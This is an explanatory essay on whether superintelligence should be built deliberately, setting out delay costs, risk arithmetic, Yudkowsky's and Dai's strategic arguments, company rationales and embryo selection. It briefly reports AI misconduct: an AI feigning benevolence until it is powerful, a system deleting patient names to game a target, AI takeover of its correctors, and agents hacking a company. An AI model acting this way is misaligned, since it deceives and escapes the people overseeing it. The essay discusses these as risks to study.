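# Should superintelligence be built on purpose, and what does delay cost?

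## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No one has built it yet. People who think someone could build it soon have long disputed whether anyone should, and when. The options are to build it on purpose, either soon or later, to take another route first (for instance, to make humans smarter and have them build it), or to not build it.

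Building superintelligence on purpose means that somebody decides when to launch it and how much evidence of safety is enough, and can decide to wait. Superintelligence could also arrive through a race, in which each developer continues because its rivals do, and competition determines both the timing and the amount of care taken. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how such a race raises the danger. Developers spend less on safety research, resist delays to install and test controls, and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. A deliberate effort and a race can overlap, since a company may sincerely intend a careful launch and still be in a race. Even so, someone can support building superintelligence deliberately without supporting what AI companies are doing now, or oppose the race without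 deciding whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

### Terms for the technology and its stakes

A superintelligence must far outperform humans across a broad range of tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in its definition. A system that designed drugs better than any chemist would also have to negotiate treaties better than any diplomat to qualify.

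Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it numerically, as AI that performs better than at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, then study patent law and practise it better than nine in ten patent lawyers, would come close to meeting this definition. Many writers treat AGI as the last step before superintelligence, because AI that can do any intellectual work can also do AI research, and each version could help build a better one.

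Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not be superintelligent, because millions of copies of a merely competent AI scientist might be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey the speed, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

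An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims that its makers or humanity intend. (Early writers called an aligned superintelligence "Friendly AI".) If a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, a misaligned system might delete names instead of finding ways for doctors to see patients sooner. The same sort of failure in a superintelligence could kill everyone, because the system might also be able to overpower the people who try to correct it. An AI aligned only with its makers may help them against everyone else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI.

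Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be a clear example. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even with billions of people living under it. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. Some economists use a narrower definition. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) count only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero.

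The opportunity cost of delay is the good that is lost because superintelligence arrives later than it could have. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives near the start of his argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If a superintelligence would have prevented half of those deaths, a thirty-day delay would mean about two and a half million more deaths. The opportunity cost depends on how much good superintelligence would actually have done, which nobody has been able to observe.

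### Whose good counts

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that sixty more years of research would reduce that chance to 1 percent. Suppose also that a successful launch would give everyone alive at the time centuries of healthy life. Should the world wait?

On the person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by how it affects people who already exist or who will exist whichever option is chosen. This view favours launching now, because most people alive today would die during the sixty-year wait and lose their nine-in-ten chance of a very long life. Children born during the wait do not change this conclusion, because whether they exist depends on the choice.

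On the impersonal view, the good of people who might come to exist also counts, and extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by nine percentage points means 90 billion more lives in expectation, more than ten times the present population. Waiting is therefore better on this view. People on both sides can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to wait.

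The two views sometimes agree. If waiting a single year would halve that 10 percent risk, waiting is better on both views. At 170,000 deaths a day, just under 1 percent of humanity would die during that year, but the risk would fall by five percentage points. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two concerns as parts of a single aim, which is for civilisation to eventually reach its full potential, and to do so soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits. They write that the weight each part gets depends on the values of whoever is judging. Bostrom has argued from the impersonal view in a 2003 paper and from the person-affecting view in 2026.

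### Dangers that grow with time and dangers that do not

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because disaster can happen in a later month only if it has not happened in an earlier one. Over ten years, the same monthly hazard gives about a 70 percent chance of disaster.

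A constant hazard also implies an average waiting time of one divided by the rate. At 1 percent a month, disaster takes 100 months to arrive on average. The same calculation converts a constant death rate into a life expectancy. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07 percent a year. If that rate did not rise with age, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007), the figure Bostrom uses for life after a successful launch. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year. Writers who want to measure the quality of years as well as their number use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

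Not every danger works like a hazard rate. State risk does: it builds up with the time spent in some condition. The example in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* is an asteroid. Without any effort at deflection, the chance that an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that it hits by 2029. Step risk comes from making a transition, whatever the speed of the transition. A traveller about to cross an old rope bridge faces a step risk, and an hour of standing on the bank does nothing to strengthen the rope. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "transition risk", as Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, points out.)

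An example with invented numbers shows how state risk and step risk combine. Suppose wars, pandemics and other background dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and launching a superintelligence carries a one-time chance of 10 percent. If the launch happens now, the total risk is 10 percent. If everyone waits ten years and does nothing to make the launch safer, the total rises to about 10.9 percent, because the delay adds ten years of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. If safety researchers use the ten years to halve the launch risk, the total falls to about 5.9 percent.

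So the benefit of slowing down depends entirely on what people do with the time. Much of the dispute is therefore about the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction by which a year of work lowers the probability that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. At a rate of 20 percent a year, a launch risk of 10 percent becomes 8 percent after one year and 6.4 percent after two. Halving the risk over ten years, as in the example, requires a rate of a little under 7 percent a year.

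The division fits AI only roughly. Bostrom grants that AI may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. There could also be a period when AI can help someone make a terrible weapon but can't yet defend against it. That period would be a state, and a slower approach to superintelligence could prolong it even while making the final step safer.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

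The strongest models open to the public come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4), and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that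 was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September. AI now also does a good deal of AI research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's measurements, says that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervised; Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. METR, an outside evaluator, examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI itself. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the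 benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

How soon this leads to superintelligence is much less clear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if each speed-up helps produce the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research. Davidson sees only moderate support for the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, since researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments.

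### The positions

Some people want to build a safe superintelligence before other dangerous technologies arrive, because it could help humanity survive them. Others would first develop more capable builders, through intelligence amplification (making humans smarter by biological or technical means) or whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Some would build superintelligence soon and accept a considerable risk of catastrophe, arguing that ageing and disease will otherwise kill nearly everyone now alive. Others would move fast until AGI is within reach, then switch to a pause (stopping work on the most advanced models for a time) or pacing (slowing that work through rules). Still others would prohibit superintelligence until researchers have shown that it is safe and the public has agreed to it.

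## The case for building a safe superintelligence first

Some of the people who most fear superintelligence have wanted to build it, because they thought that building it carefully was humanity's safest course. They argue that the present situation can't last, because scientists keep developing more powerful technologies, some of which could let a small group do enormous damage. Sooner or later someone will build a superintelligence, unless a disaster happens first. The first superintelligence may decide what happens afterwards, because it could prevent anyone from building a second. It could also protect people from engineered pandemics and nuclear war if it is aligned, or kill everyone if it isn't. They conclude that the most careful builders should finish first.

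Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of an Oxford University Press book. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that studied how to make a self-improving AI keep benevolent aims. He thought someone would eventually build superintelligence because, if humanity survives for thousands or millions of years, it is hard to believe that nothing smarter than a human will ever exist. This reasoning doesn't depend on a date, so someone could accept it and still think that the world can wait fifty years.

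### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to go along with them. Some need everyone, because they fail if a single small group defects. Others need most people, such as a majority of voters or of countries. A local plan needs only one group with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. He thinks plans that need everyone are impossible. Plans that need a majority sometimes work, but they take decades and a lot of luck. Raising a hundred million dollars for a research project is hard, but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

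The right kind of plan for AI depends on what AI turns out to be able to do, which nobody can choose. Yudkowsky considers four possibilities.

| What AI turns out to be like | What would keep people safe | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of aligned AIs can contain the rest | Laws and professional norms that most developers follow | Most people |
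| One aligned AI, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of misaligned ones | At least one aligned AI | One group |
| The first AI past some threshold decides the outcome | An aligned AI that passes the threshold first | One group, ahead of all others |
| One misaligned AI can destroy humanity despite the aligned ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | No misaligned AI, ever | Everyone |

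Yudkowsky sees no hope if safety requires that nobody ever build a misaligned AI. He thinks someone eventually would, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

Yudkowsky mainly plans for a world in which the first AI past a threshold decides everything, and calls this the first-mover effect. The threshold could be the point at which an AI improves its own design so well that each improvement leads to further ones, or the point at which it gets fast tools for acting in the physical world. In one scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, and has someone mix them into a simple molecular machine that can build better machines. Yudkowsky guesses this would take about a week. An AI that ran a million times faster than a human brain could do more than 19,000 years' worth of thinking in that week,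 so a rival a few days behind might never catch up.

Events since 2008 have not followed this pattern. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but no molecular machines followed. AlphaFold is a narrow tool that doesn't make plans, so it doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows that one of the necessary abilities can arrive years before the others. Three companies now have models at the frontier, with no single leader. However, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth as much as a one-year lead was before. If progress speeds up several times more, a short lead could become decisive.

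Yudkowsky would plan for a first mover even without being sure there will be one. An AI that stays aligned through a sudden leap in intelligence should also stay aligned if progress is slow, but a plan that relies on slow progress could fail completely if a leap comes.

A careful group has more work to do than a careless one, because it has to align a superintelligence as well as build it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares this to nuclear fusion, which engineers used in the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still can't use to generate electricity in power stations. A careful group therefore needs a long head start, or rivals who agree to wait. Belief in the first-mover effect makes both harder to get, because groups have more reason to race if they think the first to finish takes everything.

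### A remedy for other dangers

Yudkowsky expects that an aligned superintelligence could help with nearly every other problem, so he concludes that it should come before other dangerous technologies. His main example is molecular nanotechnology, which means machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. An aligned superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone align a superintelligence, and it could supply huge computers on which a careless group might build an unsafe one.

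Human researchers might develop defences without AI, but weapons usually come first. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield that can stop a nuclear explosion. Cheaper computers also let less capable people carry out dangerous projects. Yudkowsky joked that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months.

Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, replied to people who wanted to restrict AI instead, such as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. They agreed with Joy that the technology could cause human extinction. But they thought governments would struggle to enforce a restrictive treaty, because AI could also eradicate diseases and give a country an advantage over its competitors. They also expected AI to depend mainly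 on new ideas in software, which inspectors can't easily detect. Frontier AI has turned out to need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find, so this reason for giving up on a treaty is weaker than it was in 2010.

### What a delay has to repay

If an aligned superintelligence would end other existential risks, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason not to delay it. Suppose those other risks add up to 0.1 percent a year. The chance of surviving them through a 20-year delay is then 0.999²⁰, or about 0.980, so the delay lowers the chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. For the delay to improve humanity's chances overall, safety research has to lower the risk from AI by enough to offset this.

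Let *h* be the yearly risk from other sources, *T* the length of the delay in years, and *a* the risk of catastrophe from a launch at the end of it. The total risk of waiting is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *a*).

Someone who launches now faces only today's launch risk. If that is 10 percent, the 20-year delay lowers total risk as long as the launch risk falls below about 8.2 percent, which requires safety progress of only 1 percent a year. If today's launch risk is 5 percent, it has to fall to about 3.1 percent, which requires about 2.4 percent a year. If it is already 1 percent, even perfect safety research could not offset the 2 points of risk that the delay adds. By this comparison, an early launch is better when AI is already fairly safe, and delay is better when AI is dangerous and researchers are making progress.

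*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses estimates by Toby Ord to compare the yearly risk of waiting with the yearly benefit. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percent a year. The paper guesses that a launch in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about 1 percentage point, which is about 300 times the yearly state risk. If there were no other dangers, the world should clearly wait.

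Most of the remaining risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. Together they come to about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent is a little under 0.1 percent a year, which roughly matches the 20-year example.

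On these figures, a year of delay still removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. Hurrying could be right if safety researchers were making almost no progress, or if the other dangers came to 1 percent a year or more. Either is possible, because the estimate of 1 percentage point a year is a guess and the other dangers may not be spread evenly over time. If someone finds a cheap way to make pandemic viruses next year, the risk will be higher in every year after that.

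Building superintelligence early to get ahead of other dangerous technologies also leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. Governments could instead slow down the other technologies so that superintelligence still comes first, which is the approach the paper prefers. But waiting also carries a risk, according to the paper, because more groups can afford to build a superintelligence as chips get cheaper, and inspectors would find it harder to watch hundreds of small teams than a few large companies.

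The calculation also assumes that the other dangers stay the same until superintelligence arrives and then disappear. The AI that comes just before superintelligence may increase them, by speeding up the development of new weapons as well as new medicines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's Claude Mythos Preview has already shown that frontier models can threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expects that biological risks may soon follow. A group that races towards superintelligence to escape such dangers may therefore first have to get through a period in which its own work has made them worse.

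### The companies' version

AI companies now give a version of this argument as a reason for their work. In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and why, Anthropic writes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to work at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

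A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to it. Amodei says Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. It now wants binding rules similar to those for aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. A company with no frontier models could propose the same rules, but it couldn't show that a leading developer was willing to follow them.

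The companies have kept Yudkowsky's conclusion but not one of its main conditions, that researchers understand how to build an aligned AI before anyone builds a powerful one. He warned that they could not add alignment to a finished system at the last moment. In the chapter, he called neural networks unsuitable because even their makers can't tell how they reach decisions, and today's frontier models are neural networks. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if people know they don't know how, but that mistakenly believing an AI will be friendly leads to catastrophe.

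Progress since then in teaching AI human values has been more encouraging. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in a paper that an AI might learn these values by observing people and asking them questions, since no one could write down a complete list. Current models learn a great deal about what people value from human writing and from human ratings of their answers. But an AI can represent those values accurately without acting on them. In the same paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Yudkowsky now supports a ban on superintelligence.

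Some people who have worked at AI companies doubt that careful builders stay careful in a race. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe partly through luck.

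Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, goes further. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admit their products carry catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then describe themselves as locked in a race. Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who care about safety to resign. For years he had believed that the dangers were remote and that other people would solve them in time. He now regards this as motivated reasoning, driven by his wish to keep doing work he loved. An employee who concludes that their well-paid and fascinating job makes the world safer has reason to suspect the same mistake. The conclusion could still be true, so it needs checking on its merits.

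Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the race to superintelligence depends on how likely it is to finish first, how much safer its system would be, and how much its entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two careless companies are racing and the risk is 20 percent whichever finishes first. A careful company joins them, with a one-in-three chance of finishing first and a risk of only 10 percent if it does. The overall risk falls to about 16.7 percent. But if the extra competition makes all three companies hurry, and this adds 4 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is about 20.7 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

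Now suppose the careful company's safety staff take Bengio's advice and leave, and the company carries on just as fast without them. It becomes a third careless company, and the risk rises to 24 percent. So an employee can believe that the company should never have existed and still have a reason to stay. Resignations reduce the risk only if they slow the company down or help outsiders restrain it. Benton's move to METR is one way the expertise could remain useful outside the companies.

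### Which problems can wait

One argument for working only on alignment is that an aligned superintelligence could solve nearly every other problem, while other preparations would be useless without alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, AI may soon make most of today's manual searching for new drugs irrelevant. They would also leave most work on controlling nanotechnology until later, because nanotechnology will probably arrive when people already have powerful AI to help them.

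Other problems will arise before a superintelligence could help solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence that followed, so no one else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because an AI can take over more easily with help from people who are already powerful.

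Some solutions also take years. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, and politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for several years. Whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken the job well before then, so anyone who wants more responsible leaders has to act early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later.

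Agreements to share power depend most on timing. The United States and China could agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, because 20 percent would already make it enormously rich. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, almost every American would now support a rule against one person taking complete control of the government, but people who expect to gain such power will resist it.

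Governments can sometimes postpone a problem until a superintelligence can help solve it. For example, a temporary ban on settling other star systems would give people time to ask a superintelligence how to divide those systems fairly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the critical period has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. By Anthropic's figure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. That is a slightly different measure, but it is some evidence that this point may be close. Anyone who thinks these preparations matter would still have reason to want more time before superintelligence even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow.

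### Who would control it

Building superintelligence first would give one group enormous power over everyone else. The group might use that power to rule, even if it took great care to avoid accidents. Amodei worries about a sudden seizure of power, such as one using an automated drone army that carries out unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

Rival countries may act before they know what the group intends. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a country that tries to be first risks cyberattacks or even war before anyone learns whether its superintelligence would have been aligned.

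*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should serve humanity rather than its builders. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. One purpose was to give people no reason to fight over who builds it. If a Chinese team and an American team would both launch a system with this aim, each country would lose little by letting the other finish first. The proposal would also keep the builders from making their own moral views permanent. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

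Dividing the power among many projects is also dangerous if a single misaligned superintelligence can kill everyone. If ten independent projects each have a 5 percent chance of producing one, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will.

Still, Yudkowsky's proposal protects people only if the builders adopt it and others can check that they have. A foreign government can't read a neural network's aims from the outside, so it would have to take the builders' word for them, and might attack the data centres anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers write down how their models should act in unusual, high-stakes cases, such as an order from the president that may violate the constitution. If other countries could verify that the models behave this way, treaties about the models would be easier to make. A project that allowed this kind of inspection and guaranteed its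 rivals a share of the benefits would answer much of the objection. But it would need broad international cooperation, and Yudkowsky had hoped a local plan could work without that.

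## The case for another route first

The plan to build a safe superintelligence before someone launches an unsafe one assumes that a careful group can do it. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fear of a careless launch doubt this. They think today's researchers may be clever enough to build a superintelligence but not to align it. They therefore want humanity to produce more capable researchers first, by making people smarter or by running human minds on computers. Others would build AI that does limited tasks, and leave general superintelligence until much later or never build it.

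### Smart enough to build the wrong one

In 2011, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the early online debates about AI risk, argued that superintelligence needed better builders. Like Yudkowsky, he assumed humanity would eventually want an aligned superintelligence, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who should build it.

An aligned superintelligence is at least as hard to build as a dangerous one, and probably much harder. Below some level of intelligence, people presumably have almost no chance of building an aligned one. Dai thought humans were at best barely smart enough to build a dangerous one. It would be a strange coincidence if both tasks required the same level of intelligence, so today's researchers probably aren't smart enough to build an aligned one.

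Dai also expected the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident to rise and then fall as the builders get smarter. That risk is the chance that they build a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it is misaligned. With invented numbers, a weak team might have a 10 percent chance of building one and no chance of aligning it, so the risk is 10 percent. A stronger team has an 80 percent chance of building one but only a 10 percent chance of aligning it, so the risk is 72 percent. A brilliant team is certain to build one and has a 90 percent chance of aligning it, so the risk falls back to 10 percent. Dai feared that today's best researchers resemble the middle team.

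Even a careful project that never finishes can do harm. Its ideas may leak to people who care less about safety, and its existence gives competitive people another reason to hurry. Its members would also find it awkward to campaign against AI development while working on AI themselves. Dai suggested that alignment researchers stick to questions that don't help anyone build a dangerous AI, such as what makes something good, and be wary of topics like reasoning under uncertainty, which any AI developer could use.

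His alternative was to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and to try to delay large AI projects until those people grew up. He also considered drugs or surgery for adults, and brain emulation. He thought that if one of these efforts went wrong, the future would be more likely to keep at least some human values than if an AI project went wrong.

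One critic replied that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. The same species invented windmills and, much later, space shuttles. On this view, alignment needs more time but not necessarily smarter people. Dai thought time was limited, because enhanced or emulated humans would probably transform the world within a century anyway.

### Whether holding back helps

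Yudkowsky had already explained in his 2008 chapter why he would not wait for enhanced humans. If enhancement is much easier than AI, enhanced people will arrive first whatever alignment researchers do, so alignment work does no harm. If AI is easier, someone may build a dangerous one while alignment researchers hold back, and "the wait could be fatal". Holding back helps only in a small range of intermediate cases. He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which may be harder than building the aeroplane. He thought anyone who wanted enhanced humans to build the first superintelligence should work on speeding up enhancement, because persuading him to slow down would be hard.

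Dai answered that the range might not be small. If a dangerous AI is about as hard to achieve as enhancement, and an aligned AI is much harder, a group that tries to build the aligned one will probably not finish in time. Meanwhile, it will take talent and money away from enhancement, which might otherwise have come first, and its leaks and rivalries will bring the dangerous AI closer.

AI has advanced much faster than enhancement, as Yudkowsky feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to develop powerful AI carefully and now compete at the frontier, which is close to what Dai feared. Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without these companies.

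Yudkowsky has since moved towards Dai's position. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares describe enhancement as the most promising option they know of once AI development has stopped. They want researchers who are a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann and can tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Alchemists could not tell the difference, and many were sure they were about to make gold. But Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers might need decades and could not win a six-year race. The plan therefore depends on their proposed treaty to halt AI.

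### What smarter people would do

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, reviewed the options in 2013. People worried about AI could work on alignment directly, look for better strategies, speed up enhancement, or try to get faithful brain emulations before AGI. They could also improve political and scientific institutions, or recruit and train more people. Enhancement would be essential if aligning a superintelligence took a large team with IQs above 200 but people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build a dangerous one by trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this, and thought people in the lower range could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. If they failed, he would blame poor reasoning and weak philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that a higher IQ helps much with either above about 140.

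His main worry was that a good enhancement technique would spread and speed up science and economic growth in general, including AI research. He leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of getting AI right. Alignment researchers could keep the advantage for themselves only if the technique stayed secret or had a serious drawback, such as a 10 percent risk of cancer, which perhaps only the most dedicated would accept.

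Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), reaches the opposite conclusion in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). People want AGI mainly because they expect it to cure diseases and make them rich. If millions of human geniuses were already doing that, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. Smarter AI researchers would also be more likely to notice the danger in their own work, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously smarter than they were. There may be only one chance to align a superintelligence, so success depends on understanding the problem in advance, while careless developers can learn from repeated failures until one of their systems is powerful enough to kill everyone.

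Benson-Tilsen also uses Bostrom's "reversal test". Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce existential risk. It would be odd if the present level happened to be the best one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. Dai's argument gives a reason to doubt the first step, because if humans are only just able to build a dangerous AI, a slightly less intelligent humanity might be unable to build one, and would be safer. A slight increase in intelligence could even raise the risk, if the risk hasn't yet reached its peak. Dai's plan needs an increase large enough to get past the peak, and a delay while it happens.

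Enhanced people would also need good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have ordinary human emotions, which makes the problem much easier than aligning an AI. But they accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution.

### How soon smarter people could arrive

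Parents can already choose embryos partly by predicted intelligence. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a statistical model adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Four companies sold this kind of selection by early 2026, according to Live Science (2026). One of them, Nucleus Genomics, introduced a new model in September. The company projects that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to have an IQ 7.2 points above that of an average embryo from the same parents, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company's larger figure, 14.3 points, is the projected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos.

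Other estimates are similar. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points, and notes that one person's score typically differs by 8 points between tests a month apart. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives 6 to 9 points for a rival company, Herasight. The predictions have improved, since the best model ten years ago would have gained about 3 points, according to *Embryo selection*. But all these figures are calculated, and nobody has yet followed the selected children to adulthood. An American advertising watchdog found in September that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) considers such screening not ready for clinical use.

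A gain of 7 points would hardly change one person's life, but it could matter across a population, because it changes the number of people at the extremes by the largest proportion. If every family chose the best of ten embryos and Nucleus's projection were right, roughly four times as many people would have IQs above 160. That would give Dai some of the extra geniuses he wanted. It would do very little for the aim of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which is to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale, which perhaps one person in a trillion would reach naturally.

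The gain from embryo selection grows slowly with the number of embryos. Scientists are trying to make eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes as a way to give parents many more embryos to choose from. But the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is only about 3.2. With Nucleus's model, going from ten embryos to a thousand would raise the gain from 7 points to about 15. Larger gains would require a much better model, repeated selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, or editing many genes at once.

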